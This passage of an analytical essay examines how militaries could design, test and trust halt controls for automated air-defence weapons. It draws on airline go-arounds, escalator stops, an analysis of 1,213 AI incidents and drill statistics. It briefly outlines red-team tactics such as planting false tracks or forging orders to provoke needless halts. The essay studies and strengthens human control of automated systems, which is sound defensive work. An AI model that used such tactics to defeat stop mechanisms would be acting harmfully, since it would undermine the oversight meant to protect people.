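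The commander who ordered a local halt, or that officer's superior, can normally lift it. Rules for lifting a wider halt are harder to set. If any two of five signatories can halt the theatre and any two can lift the halt, one pair could keep undoing the other's decision. The signatories lifting a halt are certain to include someone who approved it only if the signatures required for the halt and the lift total more than five, so lifting a two-signature halt would take four. In the earlier model, a request for four signatures fails about a quarter of the time. A rule that is easier to meet would require two signatures and a report from at least one of the two people who approved the halt. If each of them replies in time 80 per cent of the time, at least one will do so 96 per cent of the time.

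An enemy could still destroy the headquarters during a halt and leave the batteries waiting for an order that never comes. The stock market rules cover a similar failure. If a technical problem prevents the main exchange from reopening a security, other venues may resume trading it once they have new price bands, which are three times as wide as usual for the first 30 seconds. Weapons, however, should restart under tighter limits, because a crew cut off from headquarters knows less about which aircraft are friendly. If neither the signatories nor their deputies answer by the deadline, battery commanders could resume firing manually at targets they have positively identified as hostile, and leave automatic fire off until they regain contact.

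## Checking that people would use the halts and that the halts would work

A military could assign every halt and restart to the right officers, then find in an emergency that nobody gives the order or that the launchers don't respond to it. An inspector therefore has to test the people as well as the equipment.

### Stops that people leave unused

Airline pilots train to halt a landing, but they rarely do so when the rules require it. If an aircraft coming in to land is too fast, too high or otherwise outside its airline's limits, the approach is *unstable*, and the crew should *go around*, or climb away and try again. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that crews do this in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches. Roughly 35 to 40 of every 1,000 approaches are unstable, so about one in every 1,000 ends in a required go-around.

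Those figures are based on data from about 2011 or earlier, but the problem persists. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) warns that more crews are landing from unstable approaches, and that doing so makes a mishap such as a hard landing or tail strike 80 to 100 times more likely.

Most of these landings still end without incident, so crews can easily conclude that the risk was acceptable. Many pilots also consider the limits unrealistic, according to Blajev and Curtis, who drew on a survey of 2,340 pilots. Going around is also risky, and pilots reported a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits, in one go-around out of ten. A halt rule could run into the same trouble if it told crews to halt a battery after every odd track, because they would soon learn to ignore it.

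Flight data shows airlines which unstable approaches went unreported, so they can measure how often crews skip a go-around. A military could search its weapons' logs for moments when the rule called for a halt, then count how often someone ordered one. That count would be a better measure than any drill because it comes from real operations. Blajev and Curtis also recommend automatic alerts, which they think could improve go-around decisions more than any other step. A battery's computer could give a similar alert when a supposed missile is following a friendly aircraft's flight plan.

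People without training may not think to use the stop. In the fatal Boston escalator accident of February 2026, about 12 people walked past before anyone called the emergency services, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026). The transit authority then ran a campaign urging riders to press the stop buttons. In July the same escalator caught another rider's clothing, and this time the person ahead pressed the button (WHDH, 2026). Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. The rider survived with a hand injury. One rescue can't prove that the campaign worked, since riders may have learned to press the button from news of the death.

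Even staff who know how to use the controls need time to notice a problem and reach the button. At a Washington station, a manager shut down the escalators about 57 seconds after a person fell, according to an inspection report by the rail safety commission WMSC (2026). An inspector should therefore time a halt from the moment the danger appears, because pressing the button is usually the quickest step.

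### What 1,213 AI incidents show

Perez drew the AI incidents mentioned earlier from a public database of reported harms and near harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents under fixed instructions. Perez excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

In about 80 per cent of these incidents, the models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60 per cent. Perez settled the disagreements personally or by rules set in advance. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed and found that five needed correcting.

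In 972 incidents, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. In 340 of these incidents, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either nobody had the legal authority to require it or nobody had built the technical means.

| Incidents in which a possible stop was missing | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing |
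|---|---|---|
| All 632 | 506 | 126 |
| Those with physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Those with an AI system that acted largely on its own | 5 | 30 |
| Those with both | 2 | 22 |

The last row is the most relevant to automated weapons, but it covers only 24 incidents, and Perez did not plan this breakdown in advance. The row for physical harm is less relevant than it looks, because 18 of its 51 technical gaps involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. A few involved missile-defence systems.

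These results can't show how often a military would miss a necessary halt. Suppose that 1,000 systems develop dangerous faults and operators stop 900 before anyone else notices. If nobody stops 80 of the remaining 100, a database that contains only those 100 will show no stop in 80 per cent of cases, although the true figure is 8 per cent. The actual database includes some near harms, but it is less likely to record a stop that quietly prevents an accident. Militaries also keep many failures secret.

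The study does give an inspector a reason to test the equipment before studying the chain of command. A military usually has someone with the authority to stop a weapon, but that authority is useless if the weapon can't receive the order. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) describes LOCAAS, an American munition that searched an area for missile launchers by itself. It passed its tests, but defence leaders kept it out of service, partly because they feared it would attack the wrong targets and no operator could stop it. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but it would also have raised the cost and given an enemy something to attack.

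Patriot, by contrast, can quickly return to human control, as CNAS notes. Yet it was in automatic mode during the 2003 shootings, so a crew that has the means to halt a system may not use them.

### A test for each tier

The programme below would cover the fictional theatre. The pass marks come from the earlier examples, and a military would have to set its own.

| Tier | Test | Measure | Failing result | What the failure means |
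|---|---|---|---|---|
| One engagement, launcher or battery | Timed halt under jamming | Seconds from the first sign of danger until firing stops | The halt takes under 20 seconds on a clear link but longer on a jammed one | An enemy can block the halt, so the weapon needs a control that doesn't use the link |
| A fusion node or other hub | Simulated halt | Systems that stop, compared with those the trace marked | A system stops that the trace left unmarked | The list of dependencies is incomplete, and the halt may need more signatures |
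| A sector or theatre | Unannounced calls to signatories | Share who approve a necessary halt in time, and share who approve an unfounded one | Only 60 per cent approve a necessary halt in time, instead of 80 | A two-signature halt would go through 91 per cent of the time instead of 99, so the list needs more people or better communications |
| Every tier | Red-team attempt to provoke a halt | Share of attempts that succeed, and how much of the force stops | One false track convinces every signatory | The signatories rely on the same information, so another signature would add little |
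| Every tier | Restart drill | Time until the weapons are ready, and their firing mode at each step | A launcher could fire automatically before a commander has allowed it | The order to prepare also permits firing, as in the second Patriot shooting |

For a **local halt**, the inspector could lock the launchers and feed the battery a simulated picture in which the software labels a friendly aircraft as a missile. The inspector could then separately time how long the operator takes to notice the error, how long the operator takes to press the control, and how long the firing sequence takes to stop. The display or the training needs work if the operator notices too late, and the equipment is at fault if the sequence continues after the operator presses the control.

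These drills should happen in the middle of a busy engagement, with tired crews and incomplete evidence. The UK Civil Aviation Authority gives airlines similar advice about go-arounds, because pilots who practise them only when fully prepared aren't practising the ones they find hardest to order.

In another essay for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli proposes that testers record a weapon's *permission state* throughout an electronic attack such as jamming. The permission state is the set of actions the weapon's software may take without fresh human input. A weapon should lose permission to fire as soon as its evidence becomes unreliable, and regain it only after the evidence has stayed good for some time or an operator has confirmed it. If one good signal were enough to restore permission, an enemy who jammed nine seconds out of every ten would give the weapon six chances a minute to fire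 on doubtful data. The weapon fails the test if its permission keeps switching on and off, or if a permission granted under one software version survives a change to another.

For the hub test, engineers could first halt a copy of the fusion node that runs on recorded radar data. They might discover that the guns stop too, because their radar takes its clock signal from the node. They could then briefly halt the real node on a quiet day, while other defences cover the sector, to find connections missing from the copy. The test should also cover combinations of halts, such as halting three search radars at once.

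**Test calls to signatories** should come at random hours. Some should present evidence that doesn't justify a halt, because otherwise an officer who approves every request would get a perfect score. The signatories must believe the request is real, so the inspectors have to intercept the approved order before it reaches a battery. The inspectors also need a code word that ends the drill at once if a real emergency begins.

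A **red team**, a group that plays the enemy, could plant false tracks, forge orders, imitate a pilot's radio warning or trick three batteries into halting to set off the theatre-wide alert. If it never causes a false halt, the defence may be excellent, or the signatories may be refusing every request. Testers could tell the difference by mixing in simulated faults that would justify a halt and checking whether the signatories approve those requests.

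In a **restart drill**, the inspector could cut off headquarters halfway through and check that the crews follow the rules for lost contact.

### How many drills are enough

A run of successful drills can still leave a high failure rate possible. If a halt fails with probability p each time, independently, the chance of n successes in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a halt failed 10 per cent of the time, it would pass 30 drills in a row only 4.2 per cent of the time. Thirty straight successes therefore rule out a failure rate above about 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. They can't rule out 5 per cent, because a halt with that failure rate would still pass all 30 drills about one time in five. Ruling out 1 per cent takes 299 straight successes. When every drill succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of drills gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at the same confidence.

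With one failure in 30 drills, the inspector can rule out only failure rates above about 15 per cent. Lowering that limit back to 10 per cent would take 16 more drills without another failure.

Each of the theatre's twelve batteries would need 25 drills to reach a total of 300. At one drill a fortnight, that would take about a year, which is feasible if the software stays the same. If a new version arrives every month, the earlier drills tested different software, and each battery would need 25 drills a month. An average across the batteries can also hide one bad battery. If eleven batteries never fail and the twelfth fails one time in ten, the average failure rate is under 1 per cent, but the people relying on the twelfth battery face a rate twelve times the average.

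Engineers can test equipment far more often than they can test people. A computer could send a simulated halt to a locked launcher thousands of times overnight, but crews might complete only 30 realistic drills in all. If the equipment fails less than 0.1 per cent of the time but the crews may fail up to 10 per cent of the time, further equipment tests will add little assurance that the halt as a whole would work.

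Showing that a system meets a very high reliability standard usually takes analysis as well as tests. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required the systems that end a rocket's flight in an emergency to have a predicted reliability of 99.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Showing this by tests alone would take 2,995 tests in a row without a failure. The regulation instead required a reliability analysis, including a search for single faults that could disable the system. A military could analyse its halt controls in the same way, but nobody has a comparable method for predicting whether a frightened officer will use them.

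### What is too dangerous to test

The hardest halt to test is a real stand-down. Switching off a theatre's defences would open the gap that the rule is meant to control, and an enemy who learned the date could attack. An enemy who only watched could still learn how long the restart takes.

The best time to test a halt of the whole force is before it goes on duty, when nobody relies on the new defence. Its commanders can halt all of it, see what stops and time the restart. They could repeat the test at a training range after major changes. Once the defence is in service, they can halt batteries in turn while the others provide cover. But this won't reveal problems that appear only when all twelve batteries stop together, such as a queue of crews waiting for the same few engineers.

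A *shadow halt* could test much of the rest. The signatories approve an order marked as a test, which goes to every battery over the real network. Each battery's computer checks the signatures and reports what it would have switched off, but keeps operating. This tests the keys, the links and the list of units without weakening the defence. It doesn't prove that the launchers would stop, so each launcher also needs a real halt while it is out of service for maintenance.

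Some live tests need substitutes for people. On a range, an uncrewed target can stand in for a friendly aircraft while a crew tries to divert a real interceptor. A simulator can repeat the same emergency hundreds of times and remove headquarters at any moment, but it includes only the connections its designers know about. It also can't reproduce the fear of leaving a city undefended, or show how a real enemy would respond.

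### Protecting people who halt by mistake

Crews may not use even a well-tested halt if they expect punishment for being wrong. Suppose a missed halt would do nine times as much harm as a wrongful one. An officer should then halt whenever the chance of a real fault is above 10 per cent. But if either error would hurt the officer's career equally, the officer has a personal reason to wait until the chance is above 50 per cent.

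At the 10 per cent threshold, nine halts out of ten will turn out to be unnecessary, even if the officer judges every case perfectly. If a military treated each unnecessary halt as a failure, it would be punishing officers for following the rule.

Whether civil rules allow a stop generally depends more on the reason for it than on its result. London's railway byelaws, as Perez explains, set a fine for activating an emergency system "without reasonable cause". This protects a passenger who honestly mistakes steam for smoke, but not a prankster. Some penalty is necessary, since one British train operator recorded 219 malicious alarms in a year. American workers may similarly refuse a task they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury.

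The UK Civil Aviation Authority wants airlines to assure crews that going around (abandoning the landing) from an unstable approach will be "never penalised", and AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) calls for a no-fault policy. Such a policy suits an order to hold fire on one target, but it is too generous for a theatre-wide halt, because the people who sign it have time to read the evidence and a careless approval could expose a city to attack.

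A military rule could protect people from punishment if they order a halt within their own authority, honestly believe on the available evidence that it is necessary, and report it at once. Those who sign a wider halt should also have to show that they examined the evidence. People could still be disciplined for acting out of malice, lying about the reason, or repeating a halt on the same evidence after a superior has lawfully cancelled it. An officer who keeps making honest mistakes may need retraining or another post, but commanders should keep that decision separate from punishment.

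Decisions not to halt need the same treatment. If a military punished only missed halts, officers would stop weapons at the slightest doubt, and an enemy could exploit that. The UK Civil Aviation Authority lets a captain continue an unstable approach, but expects the captain to have identified a specific hazard that makes aborting the landing riskier. A commander who decides not to halt a suspect battery could likewise record the threat that justifies keeping it in action, such as thirty drones ten minutes away.

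An inspector can check whether crews have reason to trust this protection by reading the files of the last ten people who halted wrongly. If several lost a promotion soon afterwards, few crews will believe the written policy. A sudden fall in local halts after one officer is punished would be another warning, unless the logs show that faults also fell.
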